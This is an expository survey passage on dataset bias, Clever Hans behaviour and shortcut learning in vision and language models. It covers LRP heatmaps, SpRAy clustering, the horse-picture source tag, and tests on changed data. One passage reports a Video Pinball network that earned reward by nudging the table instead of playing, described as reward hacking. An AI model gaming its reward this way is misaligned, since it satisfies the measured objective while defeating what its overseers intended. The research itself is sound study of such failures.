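The same limit applies to an early attempt at a remedy. In 2012 Khosla, Zhou and colleagues, in *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias*, treated each collection as a distorted sample of one visual world. A linear classifier gives each feature of a picture a weight, and they split the weights into two parts:

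weights for a collection = weights for the visual world + correction for that collection

Their algorithm learns both parts together but uses only the first, the visual-world weights, on pictures from an unfamiliar collection. They trained on three of four collections and tested on the fourth, leaving out each in turn. The visual-world weights beat an ordinary classifier by 2.8% on average. But the "visual world" here is whatever the training collections have in common, including any bias they share.

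### Name That Dataset with web-scale collections

Later collections are far larger, and their makers hoped they would be more representative. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with three of them. YFCC holds 100 million pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, CC has 12 million captioned pictures from the internet, and DataComp has a billion from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Liu and He trained a neural network on a million pictures from each. It correctly identified the collection for 84.7% of new pictures, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

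They then added three more collections and tried all 20 groups of three. Accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 92.7% and was above 80% in 16 of the groups. With all six collections it was 69.2%, compared with 16.7% for guessing. As a control, they drew three random samples from YFCC and trained a network to tell them apart. It could memorise small training sets, but its accuracy on new pictures stayed at about 33%, no better than guessing. The high scores therefore reflect real differences between the collections.

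People find these differences hard to detect. Twenty volunteers with a background in machine learning averaged 45.4% accuracy, although they could look through the labelled training pictures for as long as they liked. A network with only 7,000 parameters, a tiny fraction of the usual number, scored 72.4%.

One possible explanation is that the networks use technical traces that people don't notice, such as those left by image compression. Liu and He tried to rule this out by degrading all the training and test pictures. The network still scored 78.1% with heavy blur, 75.1% with heavy noise, and 68.4% with pictures reduced to 32×32 pixels. They concluded that it was using more than such traces.

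Liu and He also tested whether learning to tell the six collections apart teaches a network anything useful for recognising objects. They took a network trained only on that task, kept its internal features fixed, and trained one new layer to sort ImageNet pictures into 1,000 categories. It was right 34.8% of the time, compared with 6.7% for a network with random weights and 76.7% for the best comparison network, which had learned from pictures without any labels. So the network did learn something useful for recognising objects. This is only modest evidence that it used the pictures' content to tell the collections apart, though, because general-purpose features such as edges and textures would help with both tasks. Liu and He say that the form of the bias remains largely unclear.

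### Content or image size

A possible answer is the size of the original files. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) noticed in *What Are We Really Measuring?* that the collections contain pictures of different sizes. Software normally resizes every picture to the same dimensions, here 224 by 224 pixels, before it reaches the network. But shrinking a large photograph and enlarging a small one leave different traces, and blur or colour changes may not remove them.

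Saleknia and Sabokrou first repeated the game with YFCC, CC and DataComp, using only 10,000 training pictures from each. Three networks with different designs scored between 84% and 87%. They then ran three experiments on the role of size.

In the first, they gave the trained networks generated, meaningless textures. When the textures were 100 pixels wide and high, a common size in DataComp, the networks assigned between 75% and 83% of them to DataComp. At 640 pixels, a common size in CC, they assigned between 49% and 57% to CC. The textures contained no objects or scenes, and only their size had been chosen to match a collection, so this is direct evidence that the trained networks respond to image size. It doesn't show how much size matters when the networks classify real photographs.

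The second experiment shrank every picture to 112 pixels before enlarging it to 224, which should blur the traces of the original size. Accuracy fell to between 68% and 72%. But this procedure also removes fine detail from the scene, so the whole drop can't be attributed to blurring those traces.

For the third, Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank each picture, enlarged it again and subtracted one version from the other, leaving only the changes made by resizing. Networks trained on these "residual images" scored between 88% and 89%, higher than on the originals. The residual images are not free of content either, because shrinking a picture removes fine detail, which includes the outlines of objects.

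Together, the experiments show that the networks respond to traces of image size, and that Liu and He did not corrupt the images enough to rule such traces out. The experiments don't show how much of the 84.7% accuracy comes from the images' content.

To estimate this, Saleknia and Sabokrou avoided training on the names of the collections. They used DINOv2, a network trained without labels to produce the same output for different crops and distortions of a picture. They grouped the pictures into three clusters based on these outputs, then matched the clusters to the collections in the way that gave the highest accuracy, which was 46.95%. The same method recovered the ten object categories of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, with 81.8% accuracy.

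They also tested whether the method is sensitive to image resolution, using DataComp images and upscaled copies with the same content. The clusters separated originals from copies with 50.01% accuracy, which is chance level. A linear classifier trained on the same DINOv2 descriptions reached 76.6%, so the descriptions contain some information about resolution, but the clusters did not reflect it.

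Saleknia and Sabokrou conclude that the collections differ much less in content than the earlier scores suggested. The clustering result doesn't support a conclusion this strong, because a clustering program groups pictures by their largest differences, which need not be the ones that separate the collections. Suppose one collection showed many kinds of animals in summer and another showed the same kinds in winter. The program might group the pictures by animal and score at chance, even though the season is part of the content and separates the collections perfectly.

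The 46.95% is better read as a rough minimum. A linear classifier trained to predict the dataset names from the same DINOv2 features scored 66.9%. Some of the extra 20 points may come from traces of image size and some from content, and no experiment in the paper separates the two. Chance is 33%, so 47% is not really "near-chance". Among the correctly clustered images, Saleknia and Sabokrou found people, indoor scenes and clothing in CC, products and logos in DataComp, and landscapes and streets in YFCC.

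Liu and He's result remains strong evidence that the collections are distinguishable. It is much weaker evidence that they depict different things.

### Bias as an attribute inside one dataset

Torralba and Efros mention a problem that comparing datasets might never reveal. In a typical dataset, all the boats are on water, so it is hard to be sure that a boat classifier relies on the boat rather than the water. They recommend adding many pictures of rivers, lakes and sea without boats, to "push" the "lazy classifier into doing the right thing". They saw this as a problem of too few negative examples, whereas later work on "debiasing" treated the water itself as the bias.

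Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Not to Learn*, state the new meaning outright: "bias represents some attributes of data points, such as color, race, or gender." They express the problem through mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another and is zero when the two are unrelated:

I(attribute; label) in training ≫ I(attribute; label) in testing ≈ 0

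To create this situation, they planted biases in standard datasets. They gave each digit in MNIST its own colour in the training set and coloured the test digits at random. They also trained a classifier on bright dogs and dark cats, then tested it on dogs and cats of all shades. The comparison is now between a training set and a test set in which the experimenter has broken the correlation, and the definition no longer involves the visual world.

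*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) defines bias using only one dataset. A dataset is biased if some attribute other than the target nearly determines the label, and if a model could use that attribute in a rule that nobody intended. Examples that the unintended rule gets right are bias-aligned, and those it gets wrong are bias-conflicting. In the collection of cows and camels, where the unintended rule is "grass means cow, sand means camel", 900 pictures are bias-aligned and 100 are bias-conflicting. Nam and colleagues used more extreme mixtures, with 95% to 99.5% of examples bias-aligned.

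The meaning of "debiasing" also changed. Khosla and colleagues tried to remove what was peculiar to each dataset. Nam and colleagues train one network that is meant to rely on the easy cue, then train a second with extra weight on the examples the first does poorly on. In one experiment, 99.5% of the training digits had the colour usually paired with that digit. Their method raised accuracy from 35% to 63% on a test set where all combinations of digit and colour were equally common.

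Nam and colleagues also found that a biased dataset does not always produce a biased model. When 99% of the training digits had the colour associated with their class, a network trained to name the digit scored 50.3% on the balanced test, compared with 96.4% for one trained on unbiased data. A network trained to name the colour instead scored 99.97%, compared with 100% with unbiased training data. The correlation was equally strong in both tasks, but colour is easier to learn than shape, so the second network learned colour directly instead of using shape as a substitute. They call this kind of bias "benign".

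It is easy to confuse bias in a dataset with bias in a model. *Learning from Failure* (Nam et al., 2020) defines bias as a property of the dataset. But a reviewer for the machine learning conference NeurIPS, in a review published on the conference's page for the paper, describes its subject as "bias in classifiers, i.e. reliance on spurious correlations", which puts the bias in the model.

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Classifiers by Amplifying Bias with Latent Diffusion and Large Language Models*, define aligned examples as those that a deliberately biased classifier gets right. To find conflicting examples without human help, they take the 100 training pictures with the highest loss, a measure of how far the classifier's answer is from the label. These should include a cow on sand, but they might also include a badly lit or mislabelled cow on grass. Whether an example is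 "bias-conflicting" therefore depends on which classifier someone has trained, whereas the term originally described a property of an example and a cue.

### Either kind without the other

The older and newer meanings are independent, as two small collections can show. Suppose the world contains equal numbers of cows and camels, with 90% of the cows standing on grass and 90% of the camels standing on sand. Collection A is a representative sample of this world.

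| Collection A | Grass | Sand |
|---|---|---|
| Cows | 450 | 50 |
| Camels | 50 | 450 |

A has no bias in Torralba and Efros's sense with respect to animals and backgrounds. But the background predicts the label 90% of the time, and later papers call this kind of correlation a bias.

Collection B has the same number of pictures, but its makers sought out the unusual combinations.

| Collection B | Grass | Sand |
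|---|---|---|
| Cows | 250 | 250 |
| Camels | 250 | 250 |

In B, the background doesn't help predict the label, so B doesn't have the later kind of bias. But cows on sand make up 25% of B and only 5% of the world, so B misrepresents how common they are.

A researcher who "debiases" A by balancing the backgrounds produces B, which replaces one kind of bias with the other. Whether this is an improvement depends on where the model will be used. A model can't learn from B that the background helps when the animal's shape is unclear, which is a disadvantage in the world described here. B is the safer choice if the model will be used where cows often stand on sand.

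The example also shows that the tests from 2011 can miss a bias that two collections share. If both looked like A, no program could tell them apart, and a classifier trained on one would do just as well on the other, even if it used only the grass.

### Other standards, other biases

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, use "bias" in what they call an older, more neutral sense, which "simply refers to deviation from a standard". Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, point out that people often call something biased without saying what it is biased relative to. For Torralba and Efros, the standard was the visual world. The word has four other meanings in the same literature, each with a different standard or none.

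In statistics, bias belongs to an estimator, a procedure for calculating an unknown quantity from data. It is the difference between the procedure's average result over many repeated samples and the true value:

bias = average estimate − true value

Someone who estimates how many cows stand on sand using only photographs taken from a road through farmland will, on average, get too low a figure. This is close to selection bias. But a fair sample of 20 cows might also include none on sand by chance, and a statistician would not call that bias, because the statistical term describes the sampling procedure. Torralba and Efros instead apply the word to the finished collection.

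Inductive bias is a learning method's basis, beyond agreement with the training examples, for preferring one rule to another. Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a program can't generalise from examples without it. If all the cows in a training set are on grass and all the camels are on sand, a program with no preference between shapes and backgrounds has no basis for labelling a cow on sand. A learning method therefore needs a bias that suits the task.

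Texture bias and shape bias refer to a trained model's tendency to rely on texture or on shape. Nam and colleagues cite the finding that networks trained on ImageNet rely more on texture than on shape. Researchers established this by altering the images. Calling the tendency a bias implicitly treats human vision as the standard. The terms apply whether the tendency comes from the training data, the learning method or both.

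Social bias, which concerns unfair treatment or demeaning portrayal of groups of people, is different from a dataset's failure to represent the world. Liu and He give the example of a dataset of indoor furniture, which is mostly free of social bias but extremely unrepresentative. Conversely, a perfectly representative sample of what people write online would include their stereotypes.

In *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues surveyed 146 papers on social bias in language processing. They excluded papers that used "bias" in other senses, such as "hypothesis-only bias" and "inductive bias". They found that "racial bias" still had several meanings in the remaining papers. Some papers used it for how a system represents people who are written about, as when its internal representations placed names associated with African Americans closer to unpleasant words.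 Others used it for how a system treats people who write, as when a program gave higher toxicity scores to tweets with features of African-American English.

Their main criticism is that many papers never say what the harm is or who suffers it, even though analysing bias is "an inherently normative process" because it involves judging some behaviour harmful. About a third of the papers had no apparent ethical motivation and often dealt only with performance. The methods also did not match the stated aims. Thirty papers gave the unfair distribution of resources or opportunities as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. Readers could then tell which standard the researchers have in mind.

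Researchers also use "dataset bias" for two properties of trained models. Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) examined 415 papers in *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks* and found "bias" and "dataset bias" used for both. One is uneven performance across groups, as when a face recognition system makes more errors with women. The other is predictions that depend on an attribute, as when a bank's program approves loans more often for one demographic group than for another.

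They built artificial examples to show that two groups can differ in how often a classifier is right without differing in how often it gives a positive answer, and vice versa. One classifier was right 100% of the time for one group and 65% for the other, although it gave a positive answer equally often in both. Another was right 86% of the time in both groups, but gave a positive answer to 36% of one and 65% of the other.

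Their second definition is still ambiguous. It counts a model as biased if its predictions are statistically associated with the attribute, but they introduce the problem as one of models that rely on the attribute. A model's predictions can be associated with an attribute it doesn't use. Suppose a classifier uses only an animal's shape and correctly labels 95% of cows and 95% of camels on either background. In collection A, it will label 86% of the pictures with grass and 14% of those with sand as "cow", because most of the cows are on grass and most of the camels are on sand. By this definition it has a large background bias, although it never uses the background. To find out whether a classifier uses the background, researchers have to change the background or examine how the classifier reaches its answer.

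## Explanations of trained models: Clever Hans behaviour

Researchers who examine how a trained model reaches its answers often describe what they find as Clever Hans behaviour. The name comes from a horse that amazed visitors to a Berlin courtyard in 1904. Hans answered questions by tapping his right forefoot or moving his head, and seemed able to add fractions, read German, tell the time and name musical notes. His owner, a former mathematics teacher called von Osten, charged no admission, and Hans answered other people even when von Osten was away. That September, thirteen men, including a circus manager and several scientists, watched closely for tricks and found none.

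### The horse and the questioner

In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst (1911) describes the investigation that followed, in which he ran experiments for Carl Stumpf, the director of Berlin's Psychological Institute. If Hans could really read and calculate, he should do equally well whether or not the questioner knew the answer, so Pfungst ran the same tests both ways. In the addition tests, for example, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number to Hans, so that only Hans could know the sum. They then repeated each problem knowing the sum themselves.

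| Task | Questioner knew the answer | Questioner did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Tapping the number on a card | 98% correct (42 tests) | 8% correct (49 tests) |
| Finding a written word | 100% (14) | 0% (12) |
| Adding two numbers | 94% (31) | 10% (31) |

In one pair of tests with a card showing an 8, Hans tapped 14 times when nobody knew the number and 8 times when the questioner knew it.

Hans therefore needed something from the questioner, and Pfungst put large blinders on him to find out whether it was visual. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 tests in which he could see the questioner, and in 6% of the 35 in which he certainly could not. In another 11 tests, the observers couldn't tell whether he could see the questioner. Hans wore the blinders in all of these tests, so discomfort from them does not explain the difference.

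Pfungst watched von Osten and worked out that the horse was responding to small movements that questioners made without knowing it. After asking a question, they leaned forward slightly to watch Hans's hoof, and he started tapping. When he reached the number they expected, they relaxed and their heads jerked up slightly, and he stopped. Hans could still answer correctly when a questioner turned his back, so their faces were not the cue.

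Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. In 29 of 30 tests, he started the tapping without asking a question, just by lowering his head a little. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but kept still until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14. Pfungst also took the horse's place in a laboratory, where 25 people thought of numbers while he tapped with his hand and watched for a sign to stop. All but two made the same kind of involuntary movement, usually smaller than a millimetre, and few noticed it.

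Nobody had deliberately trained Hans to respond to head movements. Von Osten had spent four years teaching him arithmetic with wooden pins and a counting frame, rewarding correct answers with bread and carrots. Pfungst later inferred that Hans learned the head movement because it preceded every reward, while the pins and words kept changing. Hans was often wrong by one, which looked like miscounting but happened because the questioner's head had moved slightly too early or too late.

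### From the questioner to the model

Pfungst concluded that the higher mental processes behind the answers "are those of the questioner". Psychologists take the story as a warning that experimenters can pass on the answer they expect without realising it, while in machine learning it has become a warning about models. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues write that in psychology the name refers to reliance on spurious correlations. That describes what the horse did but leaves out the person who supplied the cue.

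An image classifier has no questioner, so comparing it to Hans implies a different kind of failure. Hans got his cue from someone who knew the answer, so he could be right on any subject that person understood. A mark in the corner of a photograph goes with one label in a particular collection, and a model that relies on it will go wrong where that is no longer so. The remedy also differs, because Pfungst could remove the cue by keeping the questioner ignorant of the answer, whereas a mark in an image file is there whoever runs the test.

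Pfungst also learned more about Hans than most researchers learn about a model. He could predict when Hans would start and stop tapping, and therefore what number Hans would give. In terms of the grid, he knew the whole decision rule. A report of Clever Hans behaviour in a model usually identifies one cue and little of the rest of the rule.

### Dividing a score among the pixels

Lapuschkin and colleagues looked for such cues with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that divides a model's score for one picture among the picture's pixels. If f(x) is the score for "horse" and R₁ to R_d are the shares, or relevances, of the *d* pixels, then

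R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d = f(x)

Colouring each pixel according to its relevance produces a heatmap of the picture.

A neural network calculates its score in layers. Each layer consists of simple units called neurons, which combine the outputs of neurons in the layer before. LRP works through the layers in reverse. It starts with the final score and passes each neuron's relevance back to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed:

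R_i = sum over all *j* of (contribution of *i* to *j* / all contributions to *j*) × R_j

Here *i* is a neuron in one layer and *j* stands for the neurons it feeds in the next. The procedure repeats this step until it reaches the pixels.

Suppose a small network gives a picture a horse score of 10. Its final neuron received 6 from neuron A and 4 from neuron B, so A gets a relevance of 6 and B gets 4. The picture has two parts, an animal and a printed tag. A received 5 from the animal and 1 from the tag, while B received 1 from the animal and 3 from the tag. Dividing each neuron's relevance in the same amounts gives the animal 5 + 1 = 6 and the tag 1 + 3 = 4, which add up to the original score of 10.

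Relevance scores can add up to the right total and still be divided wrongly. If every neuron split its relevance equally among its inputs, the animal and the tag would get 5 each, and the total would still be 10. Lapuschkin and colleagues use several versions of the rule for different kinds of layer, including an equal split at the lowest level of one classifier. LRP also describes how a score is made up, not how it would change if a pixel changed. A heatmap is therefore a good way to find a suspicious cue, but confirming that the model relies on it requires an experiment like Pfungst's, in which he moved his head deliberately.

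### Sorting the heatmaps

A person can study a few dozen heatmaps, but not thousands. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heatmaps into groups.

1. Compute a heatmap for every picture of a class, such as all the horses in a test set.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same size. Here they became grids of 20 by 20 squares.
3. Link each heatmap to the ones most similar to it.
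4. Look for groups that have many links inside them and few to the rest, and show examples of each group to a person.

The mathematics of the last step uses a table W, which records a 1 for every linked pair of heatmaps and a 0 for every other pair. A second table, D, records how many links each heatmap has. The difference between them,

L = D − W

has a set of characteristic numbers called eigenvalues. Every group with no links to the rest produces one eigenvalue of exactly zero, and every group with only a few links to the rest produces one close to zero. If four eigenvalues are near zero and the fifth is much larger, the heatmaps probably form four groups. (Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled version of L, which allows comparison between sets of different sizes.)

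The method groups heatmaps because the classifier may label similar-looking pictures for different reasons. Grouping the pictures instead would mostly bring together similar scenes and colours. Heatmaps of two quite different scenes can fall into the same group if the classifier responds to the same corner of both pictures.

### The tag on the horse pictures

The best-known result comes from Lapuschkin and colleagues, who compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard computer vision benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network already trained on ImageNet, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patterns in each region of a picture and adds up the evidence. The network was better overall, but the two were almost equal at finding horses, with average precision of 81.6 for the network and 80.5 for the Fisher vector classifier.

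In the heatmaps, the network's relevance lay on the horse and its rider. But in some pictures, most of the Fisher vector classifier's relevance lay on a small source tag in the lower left corner, which named the website the photograph came from. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and researchers had used the collection for years without noticing.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it "horse". These tests are like withholding Hans's cue and then giving it deliberately. They show that the trained classifier responds to the tag. Neither the frequency of tags in the collection nor the heatmap could establish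 this alone.

The evidence doesn't establish that the tag explains most of the classifier's success, although Lapuschkin and colleagues say that it relied "mainly" on the tag. Four-fifths of the horse pictures had no tag, and a classifier that detected only tags could not have scored 80.5. SpRAy gives a better description of the rule. It found four groups of heatmaps: one centred on horse and rider, one on hurdles and other features of riding competitions, and two on the tag, in upright and in wide pictures. The classifier had therefore learned several cues, only one of which had nothing to do with horses. The prediction that it would probably fail to detect horses in the real world is plausible, but Lapuschkin and colleagues did not test the classifier on a new collection of pictures.

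The hurdle example also shows why an association between a cue and a model's success is weak evidence that the model uses the cue. Both classifiers found a larger share of the horses when a hurdle was in the picture. But the network's heatmaps for these pictures covered the horse and the rider's knees, not the hurdle. Pictures with hurdles often show a horse from the front in mid-jump, and that view may have made them easy for the network. An analyst with only the success rates could have concluded that both models used the hurdle.

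For these two models, the same heatmaps show the answer to Torralba and Efros's question about boats and water. The Fisher vector classifier relied on the water. Parts of the boats counted as evidence against the label "boat", apparently because they hid the water behind them. When the picture showed a shipwreck on land, the classifier registered strong evidence against a boat, while the network still responded to the outline of the wreck.

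### Blue borders and a nudged pinball table

The neural network accepted only square pictures, so the researchers made each photograph square by repeating the pixels along its edges. For an aeroplane in flight, this usually added plain blue bands above and below the photograph. SpRAy found a group of aeroplane pictures in which the network's relevance lay on these added borders, a weakness that Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when they earlier looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

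They tested the finding by making the pictures square in other ways. For aeroplane pictures, every alternative lowered the network's aeroplane score on average, and random-noise borders lowered it the most. For pictures without aeroplanes, plain sky-blue borders raised the score. The network also recognised the aeroplanes themselves, so the border was an additional cue and not the basis of most of its correct answers.

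Another example comes from a neural network that Lapuschkin and colleagues trained to play Video Pinball, an Atari game, using points as rewards rather than labelled pictures. A player is supposed to hit the ball with flippers, but can also nudge the table, and too much nudging ends the turn. The trained network did not use the flippers. It nudged the ball through one switch four times, which earned an extra ball, then moved it to another switch and scored there repeatedly, without nudging hard enough to end the turn. Reinforcement learning researchers would now probably call this reward hacking.

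In their discussion, Lapuschkin and colleagues group all of these as "'Clever Hans' strategies or undesired behaviours", although the causes have little in common.

| Case | Their name for the cause | Where it arose | How one could remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag on horse pictures | Dataset artifact | In the photographs collected | Edit the pictures |
| Nudging the table | Game loophole | In the rules of the game | Change the game |
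| Blue borders | Training artifact | In preparing pictures for the network | Make them square differently |

The tag is the closest to an annotation artifact, since it came with the data and appeared with one label. The blue borders combine an artifact with a real correlation, because aeroplanes do tend to appear against the sky and the preparation of the pictures exaggerated that pattern. The pinball case involves no misleading correlation, because nudging caused the points and would keep causing them as long as the game stayed the same.

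In each of these cases, a person looked at the behaviour and judged it invalid. Lapuschkin and colleagues acknowledge this when they write of what "humans would consider as cheating". They point out that connecting a source tag with horses is perfectly valid within the PASCAL VOC data, and they accept that the pinball network was doing exactly what its training rewarded.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also discuss Breakout, a game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. A network learned to dig a tunnel at the side so that the ball would bounce around behind the wall and score quickly. This also gets points from a quirk of the game, but they describe it as strategic and note that human players do it. The same kind of training produced the pinball solution, which people find less respectable. LRP can show which parts of the screen mattered to each network, but a person has to judge whether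 a network's solution is a clever strategy or a cheat.

### Models that learn without labels

The tag was a problem because it correlated with the label "horse". Many current systems start from a network, such as DINOv2, that has learned from unlabelled data, so at this first stage there is no label for a cue to correlate with. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) nevertheless find that the predictions of such networks are often "right for the wrong reasons". They extended LRP-style explanations to these networks to show which parts of the input the predictions depended on.

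In unsupervised learning, a model may correctly predict that two pictures are similar, or that one of them is unusual, for the wrong reason. For example, a network might rightly treat two photographs of cows as similar, but because of the grass. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to the inductive biases of the learning methods, which lead the methods to keep some features of the data and discard others, and if they are right, cleaning up the labels would not help.

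When a network is trained without labels, it is harder to say what makes a reason wrong, because the network may later serve many tasks and a reason can only be judged against a particular task. The problem can then affect many systems at once, because no classifier built on the shared network's output can use a feature that the network has discarded.

Kauffmann and colleagues say they are the first to show that unsupervised models largely suffer from the effect. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported it for one type of unsupervised model, which learns what normal examples look like and flags those that differ. That study compared the pixels behind each decision with the area that people had marked as defective. Every model tested gave some correct answers for reasons that did not match the markings, and the mismatches differed between models. Combining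 several models reduced the problem. The results depend partly on how people drew the markings. A model that detects a scratch by its shadow would score badly if the annotators had outlined only the scratch.

### The same name without heatmaps

Some researchers use the name "Clever Hans" for a quite different kind of result. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) examined the Pitt corpus, which contains recordings of people with and without Alzheimer's disease describing a picture. They trained a network to detect the disease from only the silences in the recordings. This is a partial-input baseline, like the classifiers that predicted SNLI labels without the premise. For comparison, they used Mandarin recordings of the same task.

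| Input | Pitt corpus | Pitt corpus after noise removal | Mandarin recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole recording | 97.2% | 82.0% | 81.0% |
| Participant's speech only | 90.3% | 77.4% | 73.5% |
| Silences only | 98.9% | 63.1% | 57.3% |

The network did better with the silences than with the speech. Liu and colleagues conclude that background noise differed between the recordings of patients and healthy participants, and the drop after noise removal supports this. The 98.9% result alone is evidence of a difference in the recordings, but it does not show that a network trained on whole recordings uses the noise. That network's fall from 97.2% to 82% makes it likely that it does.

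Another of their experiments comes closer to testing a model. They trained a network only on the participants' speech, then tested it only on the interviewers' speech from the same sessions. It still identified 83.1% of the sessions correctly, compared with 64.1% for the Mandarin recordings. The network could not have been detecting the disease in the patient's voice, because the test recordings didn't include it. The most likely explanation is again the noise, but the experiment doesn't exclude the possibility that interviewers may speak differently when they know or sense that someone is ill. A network that picked this up would be doing almost exactly what Hans did.

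The term "Clever Hans" is less informative when it is used loosely. Pathak, Gupta and Jain, in *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, use it as another name for spurious correlations and shortcut learning, and Steinmann and colleagues do much the same in their opening sentence.

### What explanations can miss

The source tag was easy to see in a heatmap because it was small, clearly visible, usually in the same corner, and obviously not part of a horse. Julius Adebayo and colleagues studied harder cases in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They planted signals in training pictures, checked that the trained models relied on them, and asked whether explanations would reveal this reliance to someone who didn't know what to look for. They tested heatmaps, methods that measure a model's use of a named concept, and methods that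 rank training examples by their influence on the model.

The methods did poorly when the signal was unknown, especially when it was something like a blurred background. A heatmap can show that the background matters, but not that the blur is the reason. Heatmaps also appeared to show reliance on a planted signal in models that did not use it. A clean set of heatmaps is therefore not evidence that a model is free of unwanted cues, and a suspicious set needs the kind of follow-up that the horse pictures received.

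SpRAy makes large numbers of heatmaps easier to handle, but it has similar limits. It compares where relevance falls in each picture, so a cue that appears in a different place each time is unlikely to form a clear group. A person also has to recognise what the pictures in a group have in common. Delzer and Bender found that the method worked poorly when cues were complex and when very few examples went against the usual pattern. The second problem is serious because researchers most need to find those few examples, such as the cows on sand.

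They were interested in this because many methods for correcting a model need to know which examples have the unwanted cue. Delzer and Bender compared five such methods on small datasets with a very strong misleading correlation, which was also present in the data used to choose between models. Two of the methods do not use explanations:

- Group DRO trains the model to do as well as possible on whichever group of examples it handles worst.
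- DFR (deep feature reweighting) retrains only the last layer, on a small set in which the groups are balanced.

The other three build on explanation research. P-ClArC estimates the direction in the network's internal features that corresponds to the cue and removes it. RR-ClArC penalizes sensitivity to that direction during training. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) makes small changes to a picture until the model's answer flips, then adds such altered pictures to the training data to break the link between cue and label.

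The explanation-based methods generally did better, and CFKD was the most consistent. Bender was also the lead author of the paper that introduced CFKD, so a comparison by another group would be valuable. The result also depends on how many examples go against the correlation. When there are only a handful, methods that rely on them have little data to use, whereas CFKD can generate more. This scarcity also made it hard to choose settings for any of the methods, because a score based on a few pictures is unreliable.

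Delzer and Bender give each example a "confounder label" of 0 or 1 alongside its class label. For a watermark, 1 means present and 0 means absent. For background colour or object size, neither value means "absent", so they assign the numbers arbitrarily. "Artifact label" would suit a watermark but not an object's size, which isn't something added to the picture by mistake. However, a statistician would expect a "confounder" to be a common cause, and a watermark doesn't cause the animal in a picture to be a horse.

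### Prompters and teachers

Two other uses of the name include the source of the cue, as the original story did. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who studies planning, applies it to people who use language models, programs that produce text in response to a written prompt. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) he considers a user who asks for a plan, sees that it is wrong, and prompts the model again until the plan is right. If the user already knows what a correct plan looks like, the model may only be guessing while the user, perhaps unintentionally, selects among the guesses, in which case the user deserves most of the credit for the final answer.

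This is close to Pfungst's finding, and his control still works. Someone who doesn't know the answer can write the prompts, and a program can check the final result without giving hints. If the model does as well as before, the user was not supplying the answer. "Clever Hans" here describes a conversation, so the same model could deserve the criticism with one user and not with another.

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024), Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan describe a "Clever Hans cheat" that arises in training. Language models usually learn to predict each piece of a text from the correct pieces before it. Bachmann and Nagarajan used this method to train models to find routes on a simple map, where several separate paths lead out from a central point. The model receives a shuffled list of the connections and has to write the route to a given endpoint.

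Only the first step of the route is difficult, because the model has to work out which path leads to the endpoint. After that, the path doesn't branch, so each point is followed by the only one it connects to. During training the model always sees the correct earlier steps, including the first, so it can predict each later step by looking up one connection. It gets nearly every step right this way without learning to plan, and training then provides too little signal for learning the first step.

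When the model has to write a whole route by itself, it isn't given the first step and picks a path more or less at random. With five paths, it reaches the right endpoint about one time in five, even on new maps of the same kind as those in training. The horse classifier did well on an ordinary i.i.d. test because the tags were still there, but the route-finding model fails such a test because its cue was part of the correct answer, which it is no longer given.

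## Tests on changed data: shortcuts as decision rules

A classifier that recognises horses by a source tag scores well as long as the test pictures carry the tag. Changing the test data is one way to expose this without looking inside the model. Geirhos and colleagues based their 2020 definition of a shortcut on tests of this kind. They define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but "fail to transfer to more challenging testing conditions".

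### Four classes of rules

They reach this definition by starting with every possible rule and adding requirements, with the stars and moons as their example.

1. The widest class contains all decision rules, including useless ones. The rule "answer 'star' if there is a white pixel" always answers "star" and is right half the time.
2. Some of these rules fit the training data. They include overfitted rules, which give the right answers for the training pictures but not for new ones.
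3. Some of the rules that fit the training data also pass an i.i.d. test.
4. The intended solution passes the i.i.d. test and also works on o.o.d. data.

A shortcut belongs to the third class but not to the fourth. A model that does badly on ordinary new pictures is therefore not using a shortcut in this sense, even if its rule makes no sense.

Position, the number of white pixels and shape each gave the right label for all 4,000 training pictures. Two changes to the test pictures would distinguish these three rules. The scores below are calculated from the rules, not measured.

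| Rule | I.i.d. test | Positions randomised | Sizes randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Number of white pixels | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Shape | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Geirhos and colleagues randomised the positions and tested two networks. The first was fully connected, so each unit in its first layer had a separate weight for every pixel. It scored 100% on the training pictures and 51.0% on the changed ones. The second was a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, and this one then averaged the results. That design makes position hard to use, and the network scored 100% on both sets.

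This perfect score does not show that the convolutional network used shape, because a rule that counts white pixels would also have scored 100%. Geirhos and colleagues note that randomising the sizes would make this rule fail, but their experiment changed only the positions.

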